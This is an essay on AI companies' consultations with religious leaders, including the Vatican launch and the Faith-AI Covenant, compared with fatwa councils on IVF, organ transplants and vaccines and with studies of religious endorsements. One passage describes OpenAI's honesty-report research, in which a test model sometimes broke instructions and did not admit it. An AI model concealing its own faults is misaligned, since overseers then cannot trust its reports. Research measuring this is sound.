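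Anthropic's interest in the welfare of its models did not come from the religious scholars it consulted. The company announced a research programme on the subject in April 2025, and four months later it let some of its models end abusive conversations. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said he is open to the possibility that Claude has some form of consciousness. On this subject, the company had more to tell the scholars than they had to tell it, and the scholars could not check its evidence for themselves.

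That is a reason for caution, although Anthropic's commercial interest is less obvious than critics assume. A product that might be conscious attracts attention and makes its maker look thoughtful. But if the public came to believe that Claude was conscious, they might ask what right the company had to copy it, sell its labour and delete it. A firm that cared only about profit would probably prefer customers to keep thinking of Claude as software.

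The dispute reached the Vatican in May. Its officials had invited Anthropic to the launch of *Magnifica humanitas* because the company seemed to put ethics first. Cardinal Czerny asked Amodei, who declined, and Christopher Olah went instead. A few days before the launch, Olah read an advance copy, which included Leo's statement that AI systems have no experiences and no moral conscience. He was alarmed and proposed withdrawing, according to The Catholic Herald's *Anthropic co-founder nearly pulled out of Magnifica Humanitas launch* (2026), but went because he felt a responsibility to voice his concerns. Two participants told Dias that Olah and his team also privately urged the pope's advisers to treat conscious machines as a real possibility.

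Hale calls this an attempt to influence one of the highest forms of papal teaching and observes that no laboratory gets to edit doctrine. Olah probably wasn't trying to edit the letter, since it is dated 15 May and he saw it only days before the launch on the 25th, when the text was probably final. He may have hoped to affect how the pope's advisers explained the passage, or what the Church would teach next. If so, he had no visible success, since in October Leo was still telling researchers that machines are tools and not persons.

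Anthropic gave a milder public account. It presented Olah's appearance as part of its effort to widen the conversation about AI, and a spokesperson said the company thinks it important to engage with many groups, including religious ones, as AI becomes more consequential. Both statements are compatible with Dias's report. Persuasion is part of any real conversation, and a guest who hid a serious disagreement would have been less honest. But the lobbying was private, and the public learned of it four months later from a newspaper. The pope's advisers knew the company had its own view, while a Catholic watching the launch could easily have taken Olah for a contrite engineer asking for guidance.

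In an August 2025 essay, published before the seminars began, Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman, called work on the welfare of AI systems "both premature, and frankly dangerous". He feared that people would believe in conscious machines so firmly that they would campaign for their rights, and he urged companies to build AI for people rather than AI meant to be a person. Suleyman was selling a competing assistant, but his conclusion is close to the pope's. Both worry that talk of machines as persons will draw concern away from humans.

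Hale complains that Silicon Valley does not understand the Church it is courting. At a coffee shop he met a man who was a key contact for Catholics in one laboratory's outreach. The man did not know what an encyclical was and kept calling Pope Leo XIV "Leo XII". This is one anecdote about an unnamed person, told by a writer who earns his living by supporting the pope. Still, a company whose contact does not know how popes teach will struggle to tell an adviser's private opinion from the Church's position.

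According to The Catholic Herald, Olah was interested in whether an imitation of the Catholic sacrament of confession could influence how a model understands itself. OpenAI had already published a technical version under the same name in December 2025. Its model gives an answer and then writes a separate report on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards that report only for honesty, so the model isn't penalised for admitting a fault. On average, OpenAI's test model broke an instruction and failed to admit it in 4.4 per cent of cases. Priests would recognise the principle that people confess more freely when the confession can't be used against them, but the sacrament also requires the penitent to be sorry.

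Churches can also organise meetings on their own terms. *US bishops form new task force over AI concerns* (Christian, 2026) reported in September that the American Catholic bishops had set up a task force on AI and met technology leaders. The bishops decide who speaks for them, so there is at least no suspicion that a company chose the most agreeable theologians.

### The Faith-AI Covenant

The Faith-AI Covenant also takes control of the guest list away from the companies, because the Geneva-based Interfaith Alliance for Safer Communities organises it. According to The Decoder, the Alliance dates from 2018 and usually works with religious leaders on extremism, radicalisation, human trafficking and child protection. Its co-convener is Precognition, a London technology firm whose chief executive is Joanna Shields, according to IBTimes UK's *New York Hosts Inaugural Faith-AI Covenant Roundtable*.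 Precognition works in AI, so it has a business interest in the industry's norms.

The first roundtable took place in New York on 30 April 2026. Representatives of Anthropic and OpenAI met delegates from Hindu, Baha'i, Sikh and Greek Orthodox organisations and the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints (the Mormon church), among others. Scientific American reports that Anthropic expanded its consultations in late April to include Jewish, Hindu, Mormon, Sikh and Greek Orthodox participants. The two lists are so similar that the magazine may be describing the same event. If so, Anthropic's own programme was less diverse that spring than it appeared.

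Shields thinks religious leaders have "expertise of shepherding people's moral safety". Some of their institutions had considered AI before the companies consulted them. According to the Latter-day Saints' handbook, AI can help with learning and teaching but cannot replace divine inspiration. Such rules guide believers' own use of AI but are hard to turn into instructions for engineers. Rabbi Diana Gerson of the New York Board of Rabbis, who took part, pointed out that religious communities have different priorities.

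The organisers want to draft their principles after hearing from people in several regions, whereas the Vatican had a text ready when it asked companies to sign the Rome Call. Starting with meetings gives a Kenyan pastor some chance of changing the wording. It also means the companies help write the standard by which others will judge them.

The planned cities for the later roundtables have changed. One early list included Paris, Singapore, Shanghai, Bengaluru and Rome, while the Associated Press named Beijing, Nairobi and Abu Dhabi. The third roundtable was in Nairobi on 13 October, and the organisers scheduled one in Singapore for December. Christian, Muslim and interfaith leaders, academics, civil society groups and technology specialists attended the Nairobi meeting, according to Christian Daily's *African faith leaders discuss AI safety and ethics at Nairobi roundtable*. The All Africa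 Conference of Churches and the Evangelical Alliance of Kenya both sent representatives.

Participants discussed young people's wellbeing, extremists' use of AI to recruit, and how well AI systems represent African languages and values. The Alliance has been concerned with the first two topics since 2018, so the agenda reflects the organiser's priorities as much as the faiths'. The third is more specific to Africa and easier to turn into a promise. For example, a company could agree to publish its model's error rates in Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba beside those in English, and anyone could check whether it had.

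The talks have not yet produced a covenant. In October, after three rounds, the organisers were still seeking to establish principles. They also plan a steering group, whose membership will matter more than the guest list of any one roundtable because the group will decide which of the participants' points go into the covenant. If companies hold seats on it, they will be able to remove a clause, such as one on delaying a release, before the public reads it.

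### What the other companies have done

Representatives of Meta, Google and Amazon have met with the Vatican, ABC News reports, and Microsoft has been vigorous in its outreach. Such contacts began before Anthropic's seminars. Since 2016, technology executives and scientists have gone to Rome for the Minerva Dialogues, a yearly private conversation with Church officials. In June 2025, people from Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic attended a conference in Rome on AI and corporate governance, to which Pope Leo sent a message. Little is known about what the companies said at these events, and none has attributed a change in a model to them.

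Microsoft's most visible joint project with the Church is a digital replica of St Peter's Basilica, unveiled in November 2024 with the office that maintains the building and the French firm Iconem. Microsoft's AI helped assemble more than 400,000 photographs and find cracks and missing mosaic tiles. The replica is useful to conservators and to people who can't travel to Rome, but it has nothing to do with how Microsoft governs its models. Google set up a formal panel of outside advisers in 2019 and cancelled it within about a week.

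OpenAI has sent people to the Covenant but has mostly asked the general public for moral advice. In 2025 it surveyed more than a thousand people around the world about how its models should behave in difficult cases, and compared their answers with its Model Spec, which describes how it intends ChatGPT to behave. It then revised some passages, declined to revise others, and published its reasons along with the data. Participants can therefore look up how OpenAI responded to their views, while the scholars who met in Anthropic's boardroom have no way to do the same.

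Anthropic ran a similar exercise in 2023, when it worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to ask about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The researchers trained one model on the public's principles and another on the company's own. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's principles showed less social bias on all nine dimensions they tested.

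The same method would work for the seminars. Anthropic could collect the scholars' suggestions, train one version of Claude with them and one without, and publish where the answers differ. It would learn, for example, whether the revised model gives better advice to a grieving Hindu user. It might also find no difference, which the scholars would presumably want to know before deciding whether to attend again.

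## How fatwa councils shaped the use of transplants, fertility treatment and vaccines

Since about 1980, Muslim scholars have ruled on whether believers may use in vitro fertilization, donate their organs, and give their children vaccines made with pig products. The rulings were published and dated, and doctors and health ministries recorded what people did afterwards. Nobody can yet trace the effects of Anthropic's private seminars in this way. The record suggests that rulings have the most effect when clinics or officials act on them, and much less when each believer has to act alone.

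### How a council reaches a ruling

A fatwa answers a question, which may come from a patient, a doctor or a government minister. The scholars who issue it need to know the facts before they can apply the law, so in medical cases they usually hear from experts. They then look for guidance in the Quran, in hadiths (reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did) and in the works of earlier jurists.

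These texts rarely deal with modern medicine directly, so scholars rely on more general legal tools. Under the principle of necessity, a person in danger may do something forbidden, but only as far as the danger requires. A starving man, for example, may eat pork until he is out of danger. Scholars can also weigh the public interest, comparing the good a practice does the community with the harm. Under the principle of transformation, a forbidden substance can become lawful by changing into a different one. Wine that has turned into vinegar is lawful, and some jurists reason in the same way about gelatin made from pig skin.

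Some councils vote. In 1982 Saudi Arabia's senior scholars unanimously allowed surgeons to move tissue from one part of a patient's body to another, but only a majority accepted taking organs from the dead. Other councils discuss a question until they can issue a common text, and publish no vote count. Scholars outside a council can still disagree with its decision.

### The Indonesian measles ruling, step by step

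On 1 August 2018 Indonesia began the second phase of a national vaccination campaign against measles and rubella, aimed at about 32 million children outside Java. Rubella is usually mild in children, but a woman who catches it early in pregnancy may miscarry or have a baby with permanent disabilities. The vaccine came from the Serum Institute of India, and rumours spread that it contained pig products.

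Two days into the campaign, the health ministry met the Indonesian Ulama Council (MUI), the country's most prominent body of Muslim scholars, and agreed to ask it for a ruling. MUI's *Fatwa tentang Penggunaan Vaksin MR Produk dari SII untuk Imunisasi* (2018) records that the minister requested religious guidance on the campaign in a letter dated 6 August.

The council has its own institute for examining foods and medicines. On 15 August the institute reported to the council's fatwa commission on the manufacturer's documents. The manufacturer had used gelatin from pig skin, the enzyme trypsin from pig pancreas, and human cells. Another ingredient had very probably touched pig products.

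On 17 August, Indonesia's commission heard from the ministry's head of disease control, the chair of the national committee on vaccine side effects, the paediatricians' association, an immunisation advisory group and the director of Bio Farma, the state vaccine maker. They explained that a person with measles can infect 90 per cent of close contacts who are not immune, and that about one patient in 20 gets pneumonia. Indonesia could not easily switch to another vaccine, because a Japanese firm made only enough for Japan and the World Health Organization (WHO) had not recommended a Chinese one.

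All these witnesses came from bodies that ran, advised or supplied immunisation programmes, and the ruling does not mention any critic. A sceptic might have asked whether the 22 deaths in the ministry's figures for 2014 to 2017, in a country of more than 260 million people, amounted to necessity. The commission relied on Wahbah al-Zuhayli, a modern Syrian jurist, who held that a reasonable fear of death is enough to establish necessity and that nobody has to wait until they are dying. Reported deaths probably also understate the harm, since rubella does most of its damage before birth.

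The commission also had to address a hadith that tells Muslims to seek treatment but not to use forbidden things as medicine. The thirteenth-century jurist al-Nawawi had explained that this prohibition applies only when a lawful medicine exists. His contemporary al-Izz ibn Abd al-Salam thought the benefit of health outweighs the benefit of avoiding an impure substance.

On 20 August the full commission met and adopted four points.

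1. Using a vaccine made with pig or anything derived from it is forbidden.
2. The Serum Institute's vaccine is forbidden, because its maker used ingredients from pigs.
3. Using it is permitted for now, because there is a necessity, no lawful alternative exists, and competent and trustworthy experts have described the danger.
4. This permission ends once a lawful vaccine is found.

The document mentions members' opinions and suggestions from this meeting but records no vote. Its signatories included Ma'ruf Amin, the council's general chairman, whom President Joko Widodo had chosen as his running mate eleven days earlier.

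The commission could have allowed the vaccine on other grounds. *Knowledge and attitudes towards rotavirus diarrhea and the vaccine amongst healthcare providers* reports that scholars of the Islamic Organization for Medical Sciences, working with the WHO, had concluded that turning pork products into gelatin changes them enough to make them lawful in vaccines. It also reports that members of Indonesia's main Muslim organisations, including the Ulama Council, agreed at a workshop in 2011 that the rotavirus vaccine should count as halal, or lawful. Makers of that vaccine use pig trypsin too. If the commission had accepted such an argument in 2018, parents would have heard that the vaccine was lawful, rather than that it was forbidden but they could use it anyway.

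### Fertility treatment

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. In March 1980 Egypt's grand mufti, Gad al-Haq Ali Gad al-Haq, ruled that a married couple could use the technique with their own egg and sperm, but not with a donor's. His reasons concerned marriage and descent. Under Islamic law, descent determines who inherits from whom and which relatives may not marry, and using a donor would confuse a child's descent. Other Sunni authorities took the same view, including, in 1986, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy, a council of jurists from the member states of the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation.

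In 1999 Ali Khamenei, then Iran's supreme leader, allowed infertile couples to use donated eggs and sperm. He kept the rules on descent but separated descent from upbringing, so the child inherits from the donor and the infertile parent has a status like an adoptive parent's. According to *Religious aspects of assisted reproduction*, Shia rules on fertility treatment otherwise resemble the Sunni ones.

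In 1997, two years before Khamenei's ruling, Dror Meirow and Joseph Schenker published a survey of fertility centres in 62 countries. None of the Muslim-majority countries surveyed, including Iran and Lebanon, allowed sperm donation. After the ruling, clinics in Iran and in Lebanon, which has a large Shia population, began to offer donor treatment, while clinics in Sunni countries did not. Doctors everywhere had access to donor techniques by then, so the ruling is the most likely reason for the difference.

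Patients were less eager than clinics to use donors. Marcia Inhorn, a medical anthropologist at Yale, spent years interviewing IVF patients in Egypt and Lebanon. A study she wrote with Morgan Clarke drew on interviews with 220 Lebanese, Syrian and Palestinian men, 76 of whom identified as Shia, according to *Exploring Muslim Communities' Experiences and Barriers While Accessing Assisted Reproductive Technologies*. Inhorn reported in 2006 that most of the Muslim men she interviewed, both Shia and Sunni, rejected donor sperm because they felt the child would not be their son. Some Shia couples did use donors, as did a few Sunni couples whose scholars forbade it.

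The same review describes a 2022 survey of 824 married Sunnis by Yaarit Bokek-Cohen and Mahdi Tarabeih. Of the treatments in the survey, respondents objected most to sperm donation, but the more religious did not disapprove significantly more than the others. If people rejected donors mainly out of obedience to scholars, the devout should have objected more. The researchers recruited respondents through personal contacts and online, so the sample may not be typical. But the result fits Inhorn's interviews, in which ideas about fatherhood seem to have mattered at least as much as religious law.

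Low use of donors in Sunni countries is therefore weak evidence of whether individual patients obey fatwas. The scholars persuaded doctors and legislators, who then made the choice for patients. A woman in Cairo who disagrees with the grand mufti can't easily get donor treatment, because Egyptian doctors' professional rules bar it. Turkey went further in 2010 and made it illegal to go abroad for such treatment.

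Not all Shia Muslims follow Khamenei's ruling, because devout Shia each choose a senior jurist to follow, and these jurists disagree. Muhammad Husayn Fadlallah, whom many Lebanese followed, accepted donor eggs but not donor sperm. Some couples avoid the objection to using an egg from outside the marriage through temporary marriage, a fixed-term contract that Shia law allows. The husband marries the egg donor for the length of the treatment, so the egg comes from one of his wives. This does not work for donor sperm, because a woman cannot have two husbands.

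Iran's parliament adopted Khamenei's ruling in 2002, according to *Modern Assisted Reproductive Technologies and Bioethics in the Islamic Context*. The resulting donation law is narrower than his ruling, covering only embryos that married couples give to other married couples. For some donation requests, clinics have religious permission but no clear legal rule. Iranian experts interviewed for *Challenges of Egg, Sperm, and Embryo Donation* complained that the law gives no clear answer on donations between Shia and Sunni Muslims, between Muslims and non-Muslims, or between descendants of the Prophet and other people.

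### Organ transplants

Many donated organs come from patients on ventilators, so Muslim scholars also had to decide whether a patient whose brain has stopped working is dead, a question that divides Orthodox rabbis. In 1986 the International Islamic Fiqh Academy ruled that a person is dead when either the heart and breathing or all the functions of the brain have stopped completely and doctors have judged the loss irreversible. Two years later it allowed transplants from the dead if the donor had agreed while alive or the heirs agreed afterwards.

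Few people acted on this permission. Four decades after the Saudi scholars' decision, Saudi Arabia has a few deceased donors a year for every million inhabitants, while Spain has more than 40. *Awareness, Attitudes, and Willingness* reports that about a quarter of the people in a recent Saudi survey had registered as donors, although most thought donation important. Those who knew of the fatwa on brain death and transplants were more likely to consider donation important. This doesn't show that the ruling persuaded them, because people who already care about donation are also more likely to look up what scholars think.

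Spain's advantage probably has little to do with religion. Its hospitals employ coordinators who identify possible donors and talk to families, and other countries have copied the system. Iran's experience also suggests that organisation matters. Ayatollah Khomeini, Khamenei's predecessor, approved transplants from brain-dead patients in 1989, but parliament did not pass a law on them until 2000. In the meantime, Iranian surgeons relied mostly on living kidney donors. Transplants from the dead became common only after hospitals had a legal procedure to follow.

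In Britain, the Muslim Law (Shariah) Council ruled in 1995 that Muslims could donate organs and accepted that a patient whose brain stem has died is dead. In 2019 Mufti Mohammed Zubair Butt, a scholar at an Islamic law institute in Bradford, published a much longer fatwa. *Donatio organorum* explains that he also permitted donation after death, but only once the heart and lungs have stopped irreversibly. If a patient's brain stem has died but a ventilator is keeping the heart beating, the family could therefore agree to donation under the 1995 ruling but not under the 2019 one. Scholars around the world have issued more than a hundred fatwas on organ donation, so a family with doubts can probably find one that supports them.

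The British rulings seem to have reached few people. Between June 2019 and March 2020 the British Islamic Medical Association held eight public meetings where doctors and imams explained organ donation. According to *Informing the UK Muslim Community on Organ Donation*, 45 of the 554 people who answered its questionnaire, or 8 per cent, were registered donors, compared with roughly four in ten of the whole population. Among those who had not registered, 73 per cent gave religious uncertainty as a reason. Before the discussion began, half did not know whether Islam allows donation, 24 years after the first British ruling. The respondents had chosen to attend a meeting on the subject, so other Muslims may well have known less.

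Many of the doubters became more favourable to organ donation by the end of the session. This may not lead to more donations, because British doctors ask the family before removing any organs. I know of no published donation rates for British Muslims from before and after either ruling, and hospital statistics mostly sort families by ethnicity rather than religion.

### Measles vaccination in Indonesia after the ruling

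The first phase of the measles campaign took place on Java in 2017, before the council had ruled on the vaccine. Indonesia's health ministry reported vaccinating 35 million children and meeting its target (Kemenkes, 2017). The second phase went much worse. The ministry gave these interim figures for 24 September, five weeks after the ruling (Kemenkes, 2018).

| Area | Largest religion | Children vaccinated, as a share of the target |
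|---|---|---|
| Aceh | Islam | 4.94% |
| Riau | Islam | 26.70% |
| West Sumatra | Islam | 27.30% |
| All second-phase provinces | Islam | 51.05% |
| Bali | Hinduism | 87.47% |
| West Papua | Christianity | 91.83% |

The fatwa is the obvious explanation for the drop in immunization rates. *Indonesian fatwa causes immunization rates to drop* (Rochmyaningsih, 2018), a news story in *Science*, described how local clerics and confused parents hesitated even though the council had allowed the vaccine. The ruling certainly had some effect. In Pekanbaru, the capital of Riau, the local health agency stopped vaccinating because of it, according to *MUI edict hinders MR immunization drive in Pekanbaru, Riau Islands* (Fadli and Harahap, 2018).

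In Aceh, however, the acting governor announced a postponement before the council had ruled. According to The Jakarta Post (2018), he did so within days of the campaign's start and said the postponement would last until the council declared the vaccine halal. The council permitted the vaccine without declaring it halal, so his condition was not met. Aceh banned the programme on the day of the ruling, while local doctors and midwives argued in vain that the council had allowed the vaccine.

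*It was tidak cocok (incompatible)* (2025), based on an anthropologist's fieldwork in the provincial capital, describes the background. Between 10,000 and 30,000 civilians died in the war between Acehnese separatists and the Indonesian state, which ended in 2005, and many families still distrust the central government. In 2017 Aceh already had the country's lowest rates for almost every childhood vaccine. A year after the measles campaign, most parents there also refused a diphtheria vaccine, although no rumour had spread that it contained pig products. Measles campaign coverage in Aceh reached only 7.6 per cent, but it would probably have been low under any ruling.

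In *Factors affecting vaccination demand in Indonesia*, Jusril, Rachmi and colleagues compared vaccination coverage in 395 districts at the end of 2018. Average coverage was 73 per cent. It was 42 per cent in the 62 districts where officials had paused the campaign because of hesitancy, and 81 per cent in the others. Poor health services don't seem to explain the shortfall, since districts with stronger immunisation programmes before the campaign were not significantly more likely to reach 70 per cent.

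These figures do not distinguish parents who refused from parents who had nowhere to take their children, because a pause also keeps willing families from vaccinating. They do put a rough limit on how much the pauses mattered. If the 62 districts had reached 81 per cent like the rest, the average would have been eight points higher, at 81, but still far below the target of 95. Some parents elsewhere also refused, but geography probably accounts for part of the remaining gap. *Progress Toward Measles and Rubella Elimination* reports that a 2022 campaign also reached about 73 per cent of its target, though the pandemic had disrupted health services by then.

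Politics also played a part. An election was approaching, and Jusril and colleagues note that religious groups withdrew their support as political activity grew.

The ministry could have avoided some of the confusion by asking the council earlier. In 2016 the council had ruled that immunisation was permitted, and obligatory when going without it would risk death or lasting disability. But Ma'ruf Amin complained in Bio Farma's *Ma'ruf Amin* that the ministry did not ask about this vaccine for two years. If it had asked in 2016, the scholars could have examined the ingredients before the first injection, and the government would have had time to look for another supplier or prepare an explanation.

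Doubts about the vaccine have persisted. AP's *Halal concerns drive vaccine hesitancy as Indonesia fights measles outbreak* describes a 2025 outbreak on the island of Madura that infected more than 2,600 children and killed 20. Ayu Resa Etika, a mother there, still believed the vaccine was not halal, but seeing local children in hospital persuaded her to let her two-year-old son have his delayed second dose. She reached the same conclusion as the council, for much the same reason, seven years after its ruling.

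### The polio boycott in Kano

In July 2003 five states in northern Nigeria suspended polio vaccination. Four of them resumed within months, but Kano's suspension lasted about a year. Datti Ahmed, a physician who headed the Supreme Council for Sharia in Nigeria, led the campaign against the vaccine. His main claim was a medical one, that Americans and their allies had contaminated the vaccine with drugs that cause infertility and viruses that cause AIDS.

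Religious support for the vaccine had little effect at first. Jegede (2007), in *What Led to the Nigerian Boycott of the Polio Vaccination Campaign?*, quotes Yusuf al-Qaradawi, one of the best-known Sunni scholars of the time, who was astonished at his colleagues in Kano and thought the vaccine's lawfulness "as clear as sunlight". Few people in Kano disputed that a clean vaccine was lawful, but they doubted that this one was clean, which a legal opinion could not settle.

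People had reasons to be suspicious. In 1996 the American company Pfizer tested a new antibiotic on children in Kano during a meningitis epidemic. Eleven of the 200 children died, five on the new drug and six on the standard one. Families later sued the company, saying it had not obtained their informed consent, and the case was back in the news in 2003. Ghinai, Willott and colleagues report in *Listening to the rumours* (2013) that only 4 per cent of children in the region received all their routine vaccines in 2003. Parents who struggled to get basic medicines found it odd that strangers came to the door offering a free one.

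The governor of Kano, Ibrahim Shekarau, also had political motives. He had just won office with the Sharia council's support and belonged to the party opposing President Olusegun Obasanjo, a Christian from the south. Nigerian states control primary health care, so he could stop the campaign by himself. He said publicly that it was better to lose a few children to polio than to make huge numbers of girls infertile.

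The federal government first tried to end the boycott by appointing a committee to have the vaccine tested. The Sharia council objected that the committee did not properly represent Muslims. A second committee included members of another Muslim organisation, but the Sharia council rejected that one too because the council had not chosen those members.

In February 2004 the two sides agreed to send state and religious representatives to watch tests in South Africa, India and Indonesia. Haruna Kaita, the pharmacist who led the team in India, reported traces of oestrogen, which the polio programme attributed to impure water used in the tests. But Kano's team was satisfied with a supplier in Indonesia, a mainly Muslim country. The state resumed vaccination in July, and Shekarau had his daughter vaccinated in public.

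Ghinai and colleagues think the new supplier mattered because it let the governor and the region's traditional rulers change course without losing face. Muhammadu Maccido, the Sultan of Sokoto and northern Nigeria's highest-ranking religious leader, had already declared the vaccine safe in March and led vaccination drives himself. Religious leaders helped end the boycott, but only once people they trusted had taken part in the testing.

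Because of the delay, the polio virus spread from Nigeria to other countries, where outbreaks paralysed more than 1,500 children. The international polio programme spent over $500 million on its response. Nigeria had 202 cases in 2002 and 1,143 in 2006, two years after the boycott ended, so parents' trust evidently did not return when the governor changed his mind.

Kenya's Catholic bishops made a similar claim in 2015, when they called for a boycott of a polio campaign and alleged that the vaccine was contaminated with a hormone that affects fertility. Their boycott failed, unlike the one in northern Nigeria. *Did the call for boycott by the Catholic bishops* attributes the difference to conditions there, including the Pfizer trial and people's limited use of modern health services. Kenya's government also went ahead with its campaign, whereas Kano's had stopped its own.

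### What Islamic councils have ruled on AI

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy took up AI at its meeting in Doha in May 2025. The subject shared a day with a principle of legal reasoning and questions in Islamic finance, according to The Peninsula (2025). The jurists began with the presumption that developing and using AI is permitted. The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025) then attaches six conditions:

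1. The purpose of an AI system, its use, its funding and its outcomes must be lawful.
2. It must bring benefit and prevent harm.
3. It must not insult beliefs, religions or religious symbols.
4. It must protect information and preserve public and private rights and freedoms.
5. It must not threaten individuals, society or national security.
6. People must use it honestly and transparently, with proper documentation.

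Most of these conditions are about as general as the Rome Call's principles. The condition on insulting religions is the easiest to check, since a company could test how its model answers hostile prompts about the Quran or the Torah. The condition on benefit and harm is much harder to apply to a general-purpose model, which may help one user write a vaccine trial protocol and another write a phishing email.

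The Academy's 1986 resolution on death gave doctors two conditions they could look for in a patient. The AI resolution gives engineers no criteria as definite, perhaps because it doesn't name a company, regulator or profession that should apply it. Its two recommendations are to hold more symposiums and to study whether AI could have legal personality, an idea Pope Leo XIV has warned against.

Before adopting it, the jurists reviewed ICESCO and SDAIA's *Riyadh Charter on Artificial Intelligence for the Islamic World* (2026), which 53 member countries had already approved in March 2025. ICESCO is an intergovernmental organisation for education and culture, and SDAIA is the Saudi state's AI authority.

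Egypt's Dar al-Ifta has concentrated on the work of muftis. In August 2025 it hosted a conference in Cairo on muftis and AI, with delegations from more than 80 countries. *Egypt's Grand Mufti Announces the Recommendations of the 10th International Fatwa Conference* (Dar al-Ifta, 2025) lists the conference's sixteen recommendations. On AI, the conference asked fatwa institutions to train muftis in the technology, study future problems such as cyber warfare, build their own AI tools and warn the public against relying on unreviewed apps for religious answers. It also called for strict ethical frameworks for the responsible use of AI, based on Islamic ideas of knowledge, but did not specify who should write or enforce them.

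Dar al-Ifta also answers individual believers. One admitted to often using AI applications for rulings on Islamic law and asked whether this was allowed (Egypt's Dar Al-Ifta's *Using AI applications to obtain fatwas*). In January 2026, Aaj TV reported a ruling that Muslims may not rely entirely on tools such as ChatGPT to interpret the Quran, because the answers may be inaccurate (*Egypt's Fatwa Authority rules AI-based Quran interpretation impermissible*). Believers can follow that ruling by asking a scholar instead, without OpenAI having to do anything.

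### What carries over to frontier AI

The Indonesian procedure would suit some questions about AI. A government could put a written question to a council, such as whether schools may give children a companion chatbot. The council could hear named experts, publish its reasons and make any permission expire once a safer product exists. Outsiders would then know what the scholars had heard and decided, which they mostly do not know about Anthropic's seminars.

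A council asked to rule on a frontier AI model would find it harder to get evidence than the Ulama Council did in Jakarta. The Ulama Council's institute could read a list of ingredients and recognise pig pancreas. No such list exists for a language model's abilities, and the people who know most about an unreleased model work for the company that wants to sell it. In Kano, people accepted the vaccine only after their own representatives had watched the tests. A council ruling on a model would need something similar, perhaps testers it had chosen itself.

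Believers' obedience to a council could matter for AI products that people or institutions can refuse. Parents can keep a child off a chatbot, and a health ministry can decline to buy an AI system, just as officials in Riau stopped a vaccine. If enough of them refused, the company would lose money. But a fairly small number of engineers can train a frontier model without the consent of millions of families, and most of those engineers follow no council. If a Muslim engineer declined to take part because of a fatwa, colleagues would probably finish the work.

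Refusing AI also protects people less than refusing a medicine does. A Muslim who avoids a medicine made from pigs has fully kept the religious rule, whatever other people do, but someone who never uses AI can still lose a job to it or have their bank details stolen by a criminal who uses it.

A council might influence investors before a model exists. The Fiqh Academy's first condition covers funding, and Islamic banks already employ boards of scholars who decide which investments are lawful. The Academy adopted its resolution under the patronage of Qatar's prime minister (International Islamic Fiqh Academy, *Council of the Academy Concludes its 26th Session*, 2025). Four months later, Qatar's state investment fund took part in a $13 billion funding round for Anthropic. A scholar applying this condition could ask the fund what Anthropic's models must never do, and what the fund would do with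 its shares if they did it.

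## What experiments and surveys show about endorsements by religious leaders

Nobody knows how many Indonesian parents would have refused the measles vaccine without the Ulama Council's ruling, because the whole country heard it at the same time. A randomised experiment avoids this problem by choosing by lot who receives a message, so the two groups differ only by chance and the message. Such experiments are hard to arrange with religious leaders, who rarely let researchers choose which of their followers hear them. Some researchers have instead used events that happened to occur during data collection, such as a pope's arrival while a household survey was under way. Others have polled people before and after a papal text was published.

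The best of these studies are about masks, contraception, vaccines and climate change rather than AI. They also measure the behaviour or opinions of different groups, which matters a good deal when applying them to AI.

### Phone calls to imams in Pakistan

During the COVID-19 pandemic, Pakistan's government required worshippers to wear masks at prayers but had little power to enforce the rule in mosques. The economist Kate Vyborny tested whether a personal phone call could persuade religious leaders to pass the rule on. Her sample was 819 leaders, according to *Persuading Religious Leaders to Encourage Compliance with COVID-19 Measures in Pakistan*, a summary from the research non-profit Innovations for Poverty Action, and a lottery decided who got a call.

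To find out what leaders told people after a call about masks, Vyborny (2021), in *Persuasion and public health*, used a "mystery shopper" who posed as an ordinary worshipper and asked about attending prayers. Asking the leaders directly would not have worked well, because after the call they would have known which answer the researcher wanted. Leaders who had received a call were 25 per cent more likely to tell the shopper that he had to wear a mask. This is a relative increase, so if 40 leaders in a hundred would have said so without a call, for example, 50 would say so after one.

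Vyborny (2024) reports in *Religious Leaders' Compliance with State Authority* that including religious content in the calls made no difference. The calls worked mainly on leaders who already understood how the virus spreads, so they may have worked by prompting leaders to act on what they knew, and probably not by teaching them about the disease.

The experiment measured whether religious leaders followed a government rule about what to tell worshippers, so it does not show whether worshippers wore masks. The researcher asked leaders to support a rule the government had already made, whereas a consultation would let them influence the rule itself. Leaders did not need seats on a health committee for this to work. A regulator that wanted parents to hear about age limits on companion chatbots could ask pastors and imams to tell them, and test the approach with a similar experiment.

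### Papal visits and births

Pope John Paul II spent ten days in Brazil in October 1991 and spoke prominently about having children. Interviewers for the Demographic and Health Survey, an international survey of childbearing and health, happened to be working in the country in the weeks before, during and after the visit. In *Persuasion*, Bassi and Rasul (2017) compared people interviewed at different times and found that intentions to use contraception fell by more than 40 per cent from their level before the visit.

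Bassi and Rasul call the pope's message non-informative because it persuaded Brazilians without telling them anything new about the Church's teaching on contraception. The comparison depends on interviewers having reached similar people throughout the survey. If they had visited cities first and villages last, some of the fall would come from differences between the two.

The visit also raised births slightly, by 1.6 per cent about nine months later. Some couples had a child sooner than they otherwise would have, but women did not end up with more children overall. The pope's message had no real lasting influence on individual Brazilians, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

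A later working paper, *Religion and Demography*, estimates that papal visits to 13 Latin American countries led to between 220,000 and 251,000 additional births over the following two to five years, according to the University of Notre Dame's Kellogg Institute. Birth rates rose most where the pope had spoken about marriage, or about abortion and contraception, and fell where he had condemned premarital sex. Because the effect varied with the topic of the speech, it is harder to attribute to general excitement about the visit.

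The effect was strongest in non-Catholic, wealthy and highly educated households, which suggests that religious leaders can influence people outside their own faith. Devout Catholics probably changed less because they were already doing much of what the pope asked. As in Brazil, some of the extra births may have been children whom couples would have had later anyway.

### Doctors who share a believer's faith

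*Religious identity cues increase vaccination intentions and trust in medical experts* (Chu, Pink and Willer, 2021) reports an American experiment with 1,765 Christians who had not had a COVID-19 vaccine. All of them saw a prominent medical expert's endorsement of the vaccine, and some also saw material highlighting the religious identity of that expert and several others. Those who saw this material expressed more trust in medical experts and a greater intention to get vaccinated and to recommend the vaccine to family and friends. The effect was largest among the most religious.

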